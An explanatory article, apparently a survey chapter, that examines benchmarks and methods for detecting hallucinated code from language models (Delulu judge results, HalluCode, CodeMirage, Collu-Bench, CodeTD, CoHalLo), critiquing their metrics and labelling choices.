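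The eight judges tested on Delulu rank in the same order by F1 and by both-correct accuracy, but their scores are more spread out on both-correct accuracy. F1 ranges from 0.744 to 0.959, while both-correct accuracy ranges from 0.523 to 0.921.

The pair score is still imprecise. Under its instructions, the judge should accept a completion only if the code is valid, logical, relevant to the gap and free of invented features. A judge that rejects `from Pillow import Image` for its style gets the same credit as one that rejects it because the module does not exist. A judge that wrongly rejects a golden completion may also lose every pair that contains it, for what is effectively a single mistake.

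### What an alarm is worth when hallucinations are rare

Half of the completions given to a Delulu judge are hallucinated. On that mix, Erfanian and colleagues report a precision of 0.981 for Claude-4.5-Opus and 0.774 for GPT-4o-mini. Precision depends heavily on the share of completions that are hallucinated (the base rate), which would be much lower for a tool that checks everything a coding assistant writes.

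Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 completions are hallucinated, so 500 are hallucinated and 9,500 are sound. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, since the real share varies with the model, the task and the definition of hallucination.

Claude-4.5-Opus rejects 93.8 per cent of Delulu's hallucinated completions and accepts 98.2 per cent of the golden ones. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 completions with 500 hallucinations, it would catch 469 hallucinations and raise 171 false alarms, so about 73 per cent of the completions it flags would be hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini rejects 71.6 per cent of the hallucinated completions and accepts 79.1 per cent of the golden ones. In the same set, it would catch 358 hallucinations and raise about 1,986 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of the completions it flags would be hallucinated.

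In general, if π is the base rate, r the share of hallucinated completions that the judge rejects and a the share of sound ones that it accepts, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

When π is small, the second term of the denominator dominates, so changing golden acceptance by a few points affects precision more than changing recall by the same amount.

| Assumed share of hallucinated completions | Alarms that are right, Claude-4.5-Opus | Alarms that are right, GPT-4o-mini |
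|---|---|---|
| 50% (the mix in Delulu) | 98.1% | 77.4% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 46.1% |
| 5% | 73.3% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 34.5% | 3.3% |

Accuracy would be a poor metric when hallucinations are rare. If 5 per cent of completions are hallucinated, a judge that accepts everything is right 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini is right only 79 per cent of the time but is more useful for catching hallucinations. It reduces their share among accepted completions from 5 per cent to about 1.9 per cent, and Claude-4.5-Opus reduces it to about 0.3 per cent.

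The calculation also assumes that the judges would perform the same in practice as on Delulu, which is doubtful. Delulu's pairs are harder than average by design, so a judge may catch more of a coding assistant's actual hallucinations, which would raise precision. But the golden completions came from published projects, and newly generated code is often rougher, so a judge may also reject more of the assistant's sound code, which would lower precision.

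### Why Delulu's hallucination rate is so low

Erfanian and colleagues report a hallucination rate for the 11 models that filled Delulu's gaps themselves. This is the share of completions that are closer to the hallucinated version than to the golden one, and it ranges from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has a hallucination rate of 1.0 per cent, far below its failure rate of 15.5 per cent.

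The two figures measure different things. The failure rate comes from running the code, while the hallucination rate depends only on a comparison of texts:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sim}(\text{output}_i,\text{hallucinated}_i)>\text{sim}(\text{output}_i,\text{golden}_i)\big]$$

The similarity function is Python's SequenceMatcher, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in the two texts. This formula does not measure whether the model's code refers to something real.

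In the earlier pandas example, the gap comes just after `df.`, the golden completion is `dropna()` and the hallucinated one is `remove_nulls()`. If a model writes `drop_na()`, the program stops with an AttributeError because pandas has no such method. This is a library hallucination, but it does not count toward the hallucination rate because its similarity is 0.94 to the golden completion and only 0.52 to the hallucinated one. An invented name usually counts only if it resembles the one Claude Sonnet invented for the same gap, and a model could invent many others.

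The hallucination rate also does not count code that fails for reasons other than hallucination. StarCoder2-15B has the lowest hallucination rate of the 11 models, 0.7 per cent, but the second-worst pass@1, 37.2 per cent. Models of this kind tend to keep writing past the end of the gap, and the extra text can break the file without making the completion more similar to the hallucinated version.

The choice of denominator explains very little of the difference. The hallucination rate is calculated over all 1,951 samples and pass@1 over the 950 unique contexts, but counting pass@1 by sample changes it by less than two percentage points for every model.

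The failure rate also differs from a hallucination rate. It includes syntax errors and unfinished code, which narrow definitions of hallucination exclude. It misses some real hallucinations because Delulu's version of pass@1 is laxer than HumanEval's. A completion passes if the file compiles and runs without errors, and no unit test checks the result. In Python, an invented method in a branch that never runs would pass. The similarity measure can count correct code as hallucinated if it looks more like the wrong version than the golden text. Alternatives to the golden text are common. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reproduced it exactly in only 54.1 per cent of samples.

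For that model, the share of contexts with a real hallucination is probably between 1.0 and 15.5 per cent, though neither figure is a strict limit. Delulu's containers return an error message for each failed completion, so counting the failures by error type would narrow the range. The result would still be approximate, because an ordinary bug can also raise a TypeError.

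## Can a language model tell hallucinated code from sound code?

The most careful test so far, on Delulu in 2026, used pairs of hallucinated and sound code to test eight judge models. The strongest model classified both versions correctly in 92.1 per cent of pairs, and the weakest in 52.3 per cent. Two benchmarks from 2024 tested older models on a similar task, but neither establishes whether those models could avoid flagging sound code as hallucinated.

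### HalluCode and CodeMirage in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on HalluCode. Their prompt gave an example of each hallucination type. The example of a conflict with the user's intent was a request to print all the elements of a list, answered with code that printed only the odd numbers. The researchers also tested the models on HumanEval solutions with natural hallucinations, which they had labelled by hand.

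| Model | Usable replies, HalluCode | Usable replies, HumanEval code | Right verdicts among usable replies, HalluCode | Right verdicts among usable replies, HumanEval code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.57% | 97.80% | 89.84% | 89.08% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 13.88% | 19.36% | 70.36% | 70.10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 32.01% | 26.45% | 46.72% | 43.40% |

Each model did about equally well on injected and natural hallucinations, perhaps because the two kinds are similarly easy to recognise. But HalluCode's test apparently contained no sound code. If the HumanEval set also held only hallucinated programs, a model that answered "Yes" at a fixed rate regardless of the code would also score about the same on both.

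Agarwal and colleagues asked CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify code as having one of CodeMirage's five fault types or "no hallucination". The prompt contained the programming problem, the code, and a definition and example of each fault type. For comparison, they trained CodeBERT, a small model for analysing code, on 80 per cent of the benchmark and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy, HumanEval problems | Accuracy, MBPP problems |
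|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| CodeBERT, trained on CodeMirage | 59.4% | 68.3% |

These accuracies understate how often the models recognise faulty code, because a model that spots a fault but names the wrong type gets no credit. GPT-4 must have recognised at least 59 per cent of the faulty HumanEval programs, and probably many more. When it named a type, its precision, averaged over the types, was 0.67. Dividing its 97 correct answers by that precision suggests that it flagged about 145 of the 164 programs. The same calculation gives about 63 for GPT-3.5. Both estimates are rough, because the average gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

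If these figures are even approximately right, GPT-3.5 missed most of the faulty programs in CodeMirage but flagged nearly all of those in HalluCode. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the faults in both benchmarks, so authorship does not explain the difference. The prompt wording and the kinds of fault may both matter. Either way, the 89.84 per cent figure is a poor guide to how GPT-3.5 would have behaved with another prompt.

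CodeMirage labels 38 of the 164 faulty HumanEval programs and 214 of the 973 faulty MBPP programs as having syntax errors. If those labels are right, a syntax checker that caught only these errors would score 23.2 per cent on HumanEval and 22.0 per cent on MBPP, slightly better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did much better but stayed well below the human annotators' 81 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs about as well as the trained CodeBERT. That comparison is weak for HumanEval because CodeBERT was tested on a fifth of the 164 problems, about 33 programs, so each program shifts its accuracy by three percentage points. CodeBERT could also have learned the benchmark's peculiarities, such as the extra complexity of its faulty programs.

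CodeMirage, like HalluCode, probably tested the GPT models on faulty code alone. The models' accuracies correspond exactly to whole numbers of correct answers out of 164 and 973, the numbers of faulty programs. So the 2024 results show roughly how many faults these models caught, but not how often they flagged sound code as faulty.

### Eight judges on verified pairs

Delulu does measure false alarms, because each judge also assesses the golden completions. Erfanian and colleagues asked each judge to act as an expert software engineer and decide from the text, without running the code.

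The eight judges were five GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. In the table, a false alarm is a golden completion that the judge rejected, and a miss is a hallucination that it accepted. The last four columns give both-correct accuracy for each type of fault.

| Judge | Both right | False alarms | Misses | Imports | Methods | Parameters | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
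| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 20.9% | 28.4% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 13.1% | 19.7% | 56.9% | 73.0% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74.8% | 10.6% | 15.1% | 69.2% | 78.2% | 66.3% | 83.1% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 77.9% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 74.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 3.8% | 13.5% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 85.8% | 1.2% | 13.0% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
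| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 92.1% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

These judges catch most of the hallucinated completions, and the better judges rarely flag sound ones. The table does not include newer models, so it does not show how many of the remaining errors they avoid.

The stronger judges err mostly by accepting hallucinated code. Claude-4.5-Opus accepted about 121 hallucinated completions and rejected about 35 golden ones. For Claude-4.6-Sonnet, the ratio was about eleven to one. Erfanian and colleagues conclude that rejecting hallucinations is the bottleneck, but this result is partly due to how they built the benchmark. Their difficulty score gave accepted hallucinations double weight, so pairs with a persuasive fault were more likely to be kept. An ordinary sample of code might produce a more even mix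 of errors.

Undefined variables were the easiest type for all eight judges. Imports were hard for every judge and the hardest type for five. Erfanian and colleagues write that imports were the hardest for all eight, but in their own figures GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini did worst on parameters, and Claude-4.6-Sonnet did worst on methods. These three differences are no more than three percentage points, which could be chance with fewer than 500 pairs per type.

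The best judges made the most errors on imports. Imports make up about a quarter of the pairs in Delulu, but about 79 of the 154 pairs that Claude-4.5-Opus got wrong and about half of those that GPT-5.2-Codex got wrong. GPT-4o-mini struggled with every type of pair. It got only 58 per cent of the variable pairs right, even though a judge can settle those by reading the file.

### Imports are also hard to write

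Erfanian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models fill the gaps themselves. They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model always chose the most likely next token and could write at most 256 tokens. The table shows pass@1 for the six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with results grouped by the type of fault Delulu pairs with each gap.

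| Model size | All gaps | Imports | Methods | Parameters | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 43.6% | 37.8% | 47.4% | 42.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 64.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| 3 billion | 76.7% | 65.3% | 76.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.1% | 63.0% | 74.7% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| 14 billion | 81.5% | 73.6% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 85.1% |
| 32 billion | 84.5% | 77.1% | 85.1% | 90.6% | 90.0% |

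Imports were the hardest type at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model scored particularly low on imports in Go, at 68 per cent. Among the other model families, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite came closest to the largest Qwen model, with 82.7 per cent across all gaps. The two CodeLlama models scored 71.1 and 71.9 per cent, and the two StarCoder2 models 19.3 and 37.2 per cent.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one, apparently because it tended to keep writing where the smaller model stopped. Erfanian and colleagues ran each model only once and did not determine the cause.

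A failed import doesn't always mean that the model invented a package, either. Each container holds the packages that the original file needs, and in every language except C# it runs without a network connection. A model that imports a real package missing from the container therefore fails, just as it would with an invented one. It can also fail by leaving out a name that the file uses later. The generation results agree with the judges' results, but they are weaker evidence that models don't know which packages exist.

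### Is memory the reason?

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the import gap to the knowledge that each type of hallucination requires. A judge can reject an undefined variable by checking the file for a definition, but rejecting an invented import requires recall of which packages exist. The results for variables fit this explanation, since GPT-5.2-Codex got about 90 per cent of the variable pairs right even during the benchmark's construction, before anyone had verified the labels.

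This explains the difference between imports and the other two types less well, because a model also has to rely on memory to judge methods and parameters. A file that uses pandas usually contains nothing to show that `remove_nulls` is not a pandas method, yet Claude-4.5-Opus got 94.6 per cent of the method pairs right, 11 percentage points more than for imports. Erfanian and colleagues suggest that surrounding names and type annotations (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) help somewhat with methods and parameters. That is plausible when the file uses the same object several times, but it is unclear whether this is enough to explain the gap.

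Comparing GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gives a rough test of whether memory is the main limit on import scores. Larger models usually memorise more, so if memory were the main limit, GPT-5.4 should have a clear lead on imports. It scored 67.9 per cent, against 69.2 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. On the other types, GPT-5.4 led by 6 percentage points for methods, 13.5 for parameters and 11.5 for variables.

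A likely reason is that an unfamiliar import is weak evidence of a hallucination. Anyone can publish a package, and files often import modules from their own project. The instructions for writing fake imports gave Claude Sonnet the example `from datautils import DataProcessor`, and `datautils` could easily be a neighbouring file. Erfanian and colleagues had excluded files that depend on neighbouring files, so such an import fails in the container, but the judge's prompt does not include this fact. A careful human reviewer with the same information might accept the line too. An unfamiliar method on a well-known class is more suspicious, because a model may have seen all of the class's real methods many times.

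Claude-4.5-Opus's errors fit this account. It rejected only about 35 golden completions across all types. Even if all of those were imports, it must have accepted a nonexistent import in at least 44 of its 79 failed import pairs. A judge that simply had patchy knowledge of packages would probably also reject many real imports it did not recognise. Claude-4.5-Opus seems instead to have tended to accept unfamiliar names.

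On either account, a judge should do better if it can find out which packages exist. In related work, Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whole responses to coding requests and gave it a memo on each request. A memo might include, for instance, the fact that a package is not published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The judge classed each response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. Of the 45 responses that humans had labelled as hallucinations, it classed 42 as hallucinations and 3 as refusals.

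It also classed 5 of 52 correct answers as hallucinations, even though it had the facts. The model, the task and the scoring all differ from Delulu's, and the sample is small. Still, the result suggests that a strong judge rarely accepts a hallucination when it has the relevant fact. For invented imports, looking the name up in a registry or in the project's own files would probably help more than having the judge reason more.

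### Who wrote the faults and who chose them

Claude models ranked first, third and fifth among the judges, which may partly reflect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the faults. Erfanian and colleagues chose judges that would form comparable pairs across Anthropic and OpenAI. The natural pairs are Claude-4.5-Haiku with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude-4.6-Sonnet with GPT-5.4, and Claude-4.5-Opus with GPT-5.2-Codex. In each pair, the Claude model's both-correct accuracy is 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

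If Claude models are better at recognising Claude's faults, they should reject a larger share of hallucinated completions than their counterparts do. Claude-4.5-Haiku's rejection rate is 1.3 percentage points below its counterpart's, while Claude-4.6-Sonnet's is 0.5 points above and Claude-4.5-Opus's is 2.6 points above. The overall leads of Haiku and Sonnet come mainly from accepting more golden completions, which Claude Sonnet did not write. Familiarity with Claude's faults therefore explains little of their leads, though it could explain part of Opus's.

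The bias could also run the other way, since names that one Claude model invents may look especially plausible to another. Claude-4.6-Sonnet scored only 78.4 per cent on invented methods, barely more than GPT-5.4-mini, which it beat comfortably on every other type. But this is one of 32 results in the table and may be due to chance. A fair test would need a second set of faults written by a GPT model. Erfanian and colleagues tried using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to write faults in a pilot, but chose Claude Sonnet alone because it followed the instructions most reliably.

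GPT-5.2-Codex may be at a disadvantage because it served on the panel that selected the pairs, but the effect is probably smaller than it sounds. A pair qualified if at least one judge got it wrong, and GLM-4.7 made far more mistakes than the other three judges. In the first round it got between 58 and 83 per cent of the pairs wrong, depending on the type of fault, compared with 10 to 44 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Many pairs therefore probably qualified because GLM-4.7 misjudged them, regardless of how GPT-5.2-Codex answered.

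GPT-5.2-Codex got 56 per cent of the import pairs right in the first round and 75.4 per cent on the finished benchmark. It also improved on the other three types, even though the removal of easy pairs should have lowered its scores. The scores probably rose because some first-round labels were wrong, so that GPT-5.2-Codex had lost points for accepting "hallucinations" that were real code. Erfanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they removed such pairs before the final test by running the code. The first-round scores are therefore poor evidence that strong models fail to recognise hallucinated code.

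The remaining bias affects the ranking. Claude-4.5-Opus leads GPT-5.2-Codex by 3.9 percentage points, but its possible familiarity with the faults and the selection against GPT-5.2-Codex could together explain that lead. The 40-point gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for either effect to explain.

### Models reviewing their own code

A coding assistant often reviews code it has just written, and it may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. None of the three benchmarks tests this properly. In Delulu, no model both fills the gaps and acts as a judge. In HalluCode and CodeMirage, GPT-3.5 did judge its own faulty code, but it had been instructed to make that code wrong, which differs from overlooking a mistake it made while trying to write correct code.

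A proper test would have several models solve the same tasks and then judge every solution, including their own. If a model missed more hallucinations in its own code than the other models did in that code, this would be evidence that it has particular trouble detecting its own mistakes. Comparing a model's accuracy on its own code with its accuracy on other models' code would not be enough, because some models make subtler mistakes than others.

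A reviewing model can also hallucinate. *HalluJudge* (2026) examines review comments that a language model wrote about software projects at the software company Atlassian. Some comments had no basis in the code under review. The paper's detector, which compares each comment with the code, reached an F1 score of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009. On average, 67 per cent of its assessments agreed with developers' preferences about the comments. Delulu does not cover this problem because it scores only the judge's verdict, not its reasoning.

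### Larger faults and other signals

The average completion in Delulu is two lines long and has only one wrong element, so a judge has fewer places to look for the fault than a reviewer of a long program would. The surrounding files are realistic, averaging about 153 lines and containing more branches than those in comparable benchmarks. But the 92.1 per cent figure does not measure how often Claude-4.5-Opus would notice a plausible program that solves the wrong problem, which CodeMirage and HalluCode count as hallucinated.

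Voronkova and colleagues, who use a broader definition of hallucination, examine a code model's attention maps instead of asking a model for a verdict. These maps record how strongly the model links each token to the others. The researchers hypothesize that correct solutions have a more coherent pattern of links to the task description. They trained a classifier, CodeTD, on features of these patterns and report that it carries over to other benchmarks and code models. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model that returns only text.

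*Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation* instead uses a model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations. It compares existing uncertainty measures and proposes a detector trained on code with line-by-line hallucination labels. Such methods could find faults that a judge would approve, but a model can also be confident about a package that does not exist.

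## Naming the fault and finding where it starts

A model can flag a program as hallucinated without correctly identifying the type of fault. GPT-3.5, tested on HalluCode in 2024, flagged about 90 per cent of the faulty programs, both when Liu and colleagues had injected the faults and when models had made them while solving HumanEval problems. Among the faults it flagged, it named the right type for 51.67 per cent of the injected ones but only 32.88 per cent of those made by models.

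### Type accuracy on HalluCode

The table gives type accuracy in per cent. The top row leaves out programs that the model failed to flag, while the rows for single types count them as wrong. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Type of fault | GPT-3.5, injected | GPT-3.5, natural | CodeLlama-7B, injected | CodeLlama-7B, natural | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, injected | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
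| All types | 51.67 | 32.88 | 26.40 | 36.03 | 28.10 | 33.91 |
| Conflict with intent | 44.89 | 28.50 | 25.91 | 31.08 | 17.86 | 13.89 |
| Inconsistency | 43.98 | 30.71 | 21.77 | 22.12 | 13.08 | 16.22 |
| Repetition | 49.08 | 52.94 | 7.53 | – | 11.06 | – |
| Knowledge conflict | 50.41 | 14.29 | 9.09 | – | 6.04 | – |
| Dead code | 32.43 | 8.82 | 9.38 | 33.33 | 2.78 | – |

The models that recognised more faults were not always better at naming them. On natural faults, DeepSeek-Coder flagged programs in a share of its usable replies that was less than half of GPT-3.5's, but it correctly named the fault in a slightly larger share of the programs it flagged. This comparison is shaky because only about a quarter of DeepSeek-Coder's replies were usable.

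Type accuracy also helps to interpret the recognition scores, because the recognition test apparently contained no sound code. A model that flagged everything and always named a conflict with the user's intent would have a type accuracy of 32.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored well above that on the injected faults, at 51.67 per cent, so it must have identified many of them. On the natural faults it scored only 32.88 per cent. The same strategy would probably score about as well there, since HalluCode's quotas follow the mix of types in hand-labelled programs. GPT-3.5's score on natural faults is therefore weak evidence that it found what was wrong, although it clearly did better than guessing on repetition.

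### Faults that fit two categories

Dead code was the hardest type for GPT-3.5 on both sets. Liu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because spotting a useless statement requires a deeper analysis of what the program does, and human developers find it hard too. (It was not the hardest for CodeLlama, which did worst on injected repetition.)

The scoring probably understates GPT-3.5's performance on natural programs. The prompt asked for one fault type per program, but natural programs often contain several faults, and Liu and colleagues noticed that dead code tends to appear alongside other problems. Suppose a program contains both a repeated block and an unused variable. If GPT-3.5 answers "repetition", it is right, but the program still counts as a failure in the dead-code row. The 8.82 per cent therefore depends partly on which of several real faults GPT-3.5 reported.

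A single fault can also fit two categories. CodeRL, an early code model, defined a variable called `max_len_str` and a few lines later referred to `max_len_len_str`, which does not exist. Liu and colleagues classified this as a knowledge conflict, so a model that answered "inconsistency" would be marked wrong, even though the invented name conflicts with the earlier line. The later version of the paper lists variable names among the facts that surrounding code establishes, which suggests the same error would now count as an inconsistency. In Tian and colleagues' scheme, it would be a naming hallucination.

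CodeMirage allows a rough estimate of how much such ambiguity lowers accuracy. Its human annotators agreed with the intended type for 81 per cent of the items they checked. If HalluCode's labels are equally debatable, ambiguity would explain about 19 of the 48 percentage points that GPT-3.5 missed on injected faults, and the model's own mistakes the other 29. The two benchmarks have different categories, so the true split could be quite different. Asking people to classify a sample of HalluCode items without seeing the labels would give a proper ceiling for model accuracy.

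### Predicting the first wrong token

Localisation avoids the dispute over categories, but it requires defining where a fault begins. In Collu-Bench, the predictor receives a program that has already failed its tests and has to find the first incorrect token, without naming the fault. Because a problem can have many correct solutions, Jiang and colleagues label the token where the failing program first differs from the correct solution it matches for longest. The code before that token is therefore also the beginning of a correct program.

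For each token, Collu-Bench records the 100 highest probabilities that the model assigned and the token's type (keyword, operator, identifier and so on). These records show that models tend to be less confident when they go wrong, although they often give a high probability to the token that ends the output even when they stop too early. Keywords have the highest error rate in all five datasets, from 4.67 per cent in HumanEval-Java to 22.79 per cent in Defects4J. The labelling method may partly explain this, because a program that solves the problem differently from the known solutions usually first differs from them at the start of a statement, where keywords such as `if`, `for` and `return` tend to appear.

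Jiang and colleagues trained nine predictors. Five conventional classifiers, including a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), used each token's probabilities, type and position to classify it separately. Four neural networks, including an LSTM, which reads a sequence in order, took in the probabilities and types of all the tokens and selected one token. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the individual datasets, the researchers trained a separate predictor on each dataset.

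| Data | Random forest | LSTM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets together | 33.09 | 33.15 | 33.15 (LSTM) |
| MBPP | 30.61 | 21.52 | 30.61 (random forest) |
| HumanEval | 16.73 | 17.90 | 20.09 (transformer) |
| HumanEval-Java | 29.69 | 36.36 | 42.86 (convolutional network) |
| Defects4J | 32.27 | 31.19 | 32.27 (random forest) |
| SWE-bench | 37.62 | 37.98 | 38.38 (convolutional network) |

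The transformer was the weakest predictor on the combined data, with 23.03 per cent in the results and 22.03 per cent in the abstract.

Developers agreed with 86 of the 100 labels they reviewed, so wrong labels explain only part of the low accuracy. The scoring is also strict, because a prediction one token away from the label counts as wrong. To locate a fault, the conventional classifiers had to mark every earlier token as correct and then flag the faulty one. If a classifier is right about each token 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its chance of locating a fault at token 50 exactly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

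The predictors also had limited input. Their features describe the model's confidence and the type of token it wrote, but include neither the task description nor the words of the code. A predictor could detect low confidence in an operator, but not that the task required `>` where the model wrote `<`. Collu-Bench includes the error messages from the failed tests, which often point to the relevant lines, but the predictors did not use them. The 33.15 per cent therefore measures how well these predictors located the fault from confidence and token types, and is little evidence of how well a language model that reads the code could locate it.

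The high accuracy on SWE-bench is surprising because its labels are probably among the least reliable. There are few known correct solutions to compare each program against, so the first mismatch may come early in most programs and so be easier to guess. A baseline that always picked one of the first few tokens would test this.

Predictors trained on one open model's failures often worked about as well on another's, but they transferred poorly to and from GPT-4o-mini. A random forest trained on GPT-4o-mini's failures reached 34.21 per cent on GPT-4o-mini itself, but at most 4.89 per cent on any other model. Random forests trained on the other models reached between 5.56 and 19.20 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, and the LSTMs stayed below 0.5 per cent. A detector tuned to one model's confidence may therefore be useless on another's. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was much more confident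 than the others when it was wrong, which could explain the poor transfer. The scores close to zero could also mean that its probabilities came in a different form from those of models the researchers ran themselves.

### Probabilities, repeated samples and attention

If a model is uncertain when it hallucinates code, its token probabilities should reveal it. The simplest method averages the log-probabilities over the whole program and treats a low average as a sign of possible hallucination, but a single low-probability token barely changes the average. In a program of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, reducing one token's probability to 0.10 lowers the average (the geometric mean) only from 0.95 to 0.93.

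Voronkova and colleagues (2026) used this average log-probability as one of their baselines. They measured detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failing program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For code by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the average log-probability scored 60.7 per cent on MBPP and 50.1 per cent on BigCodeBench, which the researchers consider the most practically relevant of their benchmarks. Asking the model to check its own answer was close to guessing on both, at 51.0 and 52.9 per cent.

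Another way to look for uncertainty is repeated sampling, in which the user requests the same program several times and checks whether the answers agree. If a model writes `dropna` in nine samples out of ten, it has probably learned the name, whereas ten different names suggest that it is making them up. Correct programs can look very different, so whole programs have to be compared by something like their outputs on the same inputs rather than by their text. Agreement checks also miss mistakes that a model makes every time, such as a package name it consistently invents. Gao and colleagues warn that high confidence does not guarantee correctness and can make hallucinations harder to notice.

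CodeTD, Voronkova and colleagues' own detector, uses the attention maps to measure how closely the generated code is tied to the request. It turns each map into a network of tokens in which the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention between them. It treats the tokens of the request as already joined, then adds the shortest links first until every generated token is connected. The main feature is the total length of these links, which is larger when the code is more loosely tied to the request. For example, suppose one generated token has an attention of 0.9 to the request, and a second has 0.3 to the request and 0.6 to the first token. The shortest links have lengths 0.1 and 0.4, so the total is 0.5. CodeTD computes this and five other features for every attention head (a unit of the model that produces one map), and a classifier learns from test results which values go with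 failing code.

For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, CodeTD reached 86.4 per cent on HumanEval, 81.2 per cent on MBPP and 69.2 per cent on BigCodeBench. Programs for the same problem never appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could not score well by memorising which problems were hard. CodeTD's advantage over other attention-based methods is smaller than its advantage over token probabilities. The best of those methods scored 67.6 per cent on BigCodeBench, and the 1.6-point gap is well within the variation between test runs.

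CodeTD can also take its attention maps from a model other than the one that wrote the code. Maps from the 6.7-billion-parameter Magicoder usually worked best, ahead of those from a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. A developer could therefore, in principle, use an open model to check code from a closed commercial one, though accuracy may differ on such code. CodeTD predicts only whether a program will fail its tests. Its score does not distinguish an invented method from an ordinary bug or identify the faulty line.

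### Ranking the suspicious lines

*CoHalLo* (2025) does identify the hallucinated lines, using the hidden states (internal numerical representations) of a separate checking model. The researchers had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, each write five answers to 500 problems from HumanEval and APPS. Pairs of annotators then examined the 15,000 answers, found hallucinations in 6,683 (nearly 45 per cent) and marked the lines. The high share suggests that the definition of hallucination includes many ordinary wrong solutions. Still, the labels come from people looking for hallucinations, not from test results alone.

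The researchers trained small code models to classify answers as hallucinated or not. A second network, the probe, then tried to rebuild the program's syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure) from each classifier's hidden states. The researchers reasoned that training strengthens the information that matters for the verdict, so the parts of the tree that the probe can still recover should be the suspicious ones. Each recovered part adds 1 point to its tokens, or 1.5 points if it is a loop, a condition or similar. The method then ranks lines by their points, with the most suspicious first.

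GraphCodeBERT, used as the checker, was far more reliable at recognising hallucinated programs than at helping to locate the fault. Its F1 score for recognition was 0.86, but the top-ranked line was hallucinated in only 42.5 per cent of cases. At least one hallucinated line was among the top three in 61.5 per cent of cases, the top five in 73.6 per cent and the top ten in 83.3 per cent.

All the top-k figures correspond to whole numbers out of 174, so the test set may have held only 174 programs, which would give the 42.5 per cent a margin of error of about seven points either way. A ranking of ten lines is also little help if the program has only twelve. The ranking looks weaker on another of the paper's measures. A reader following it would have to inspect 15.5 per cent of all the code to find 20 per cent of the hallucinated lines, compared with about 20 per cent when reading lines in random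 order. The researchers claim better results than other methods, but their localisation table compares only four versions of CoHalLo.

### What a correct location adds

Lee and colleagues note that users often struggle to identify and fix hallucinated code. If a warning covers a whole 150-line file and the fault is a call to the nonexistent `df.remove_nulls()`, the developer may have to check every library call. Marking the line lets the developer confirm the fault, or dismiss a false alarm, with a quick check of the pandas documentation.

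Collu-Bench labels the first wrong token, and the code before that token is also the start of a known correct solution. A developer or a model could keep that code and rewrite only what follows. In CoHalLo, the code above a marked line is not guaranteed to begin a correct solution.

A wrong location can lead a developer to study a correct line and then trust the rest, which wastes time. CoHalLo's top-ranked line was wrong more often than right, so its ranking is more useful as a reading order than as a diagnosis. The researchers expect localisation to make review more efficient, but they measured rankings, not review time. Some faults also have no line to mark. If a function lacks a check for an empty list, every line in it may be correct, and the developer needs to know what is missing and where it should go.

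## Checking code with tools instead of a model

A language model that judges code has to rely on what it remembers about a library. Ordinary software can look up the library's contents instead, and it gives the same answer every time. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, give the example of an invented pandas function, `read_exel`. A program might use it like this:

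```python
import pandas as pd
table = pd.read_exel("sales.xlsx")
```

The real function is `read_excel`, so the program fails when it reaches the second line. Type checkers, library grammars and registry lookups can all check the program without running it, but they use different sources of information.

### Three ways to look up a name

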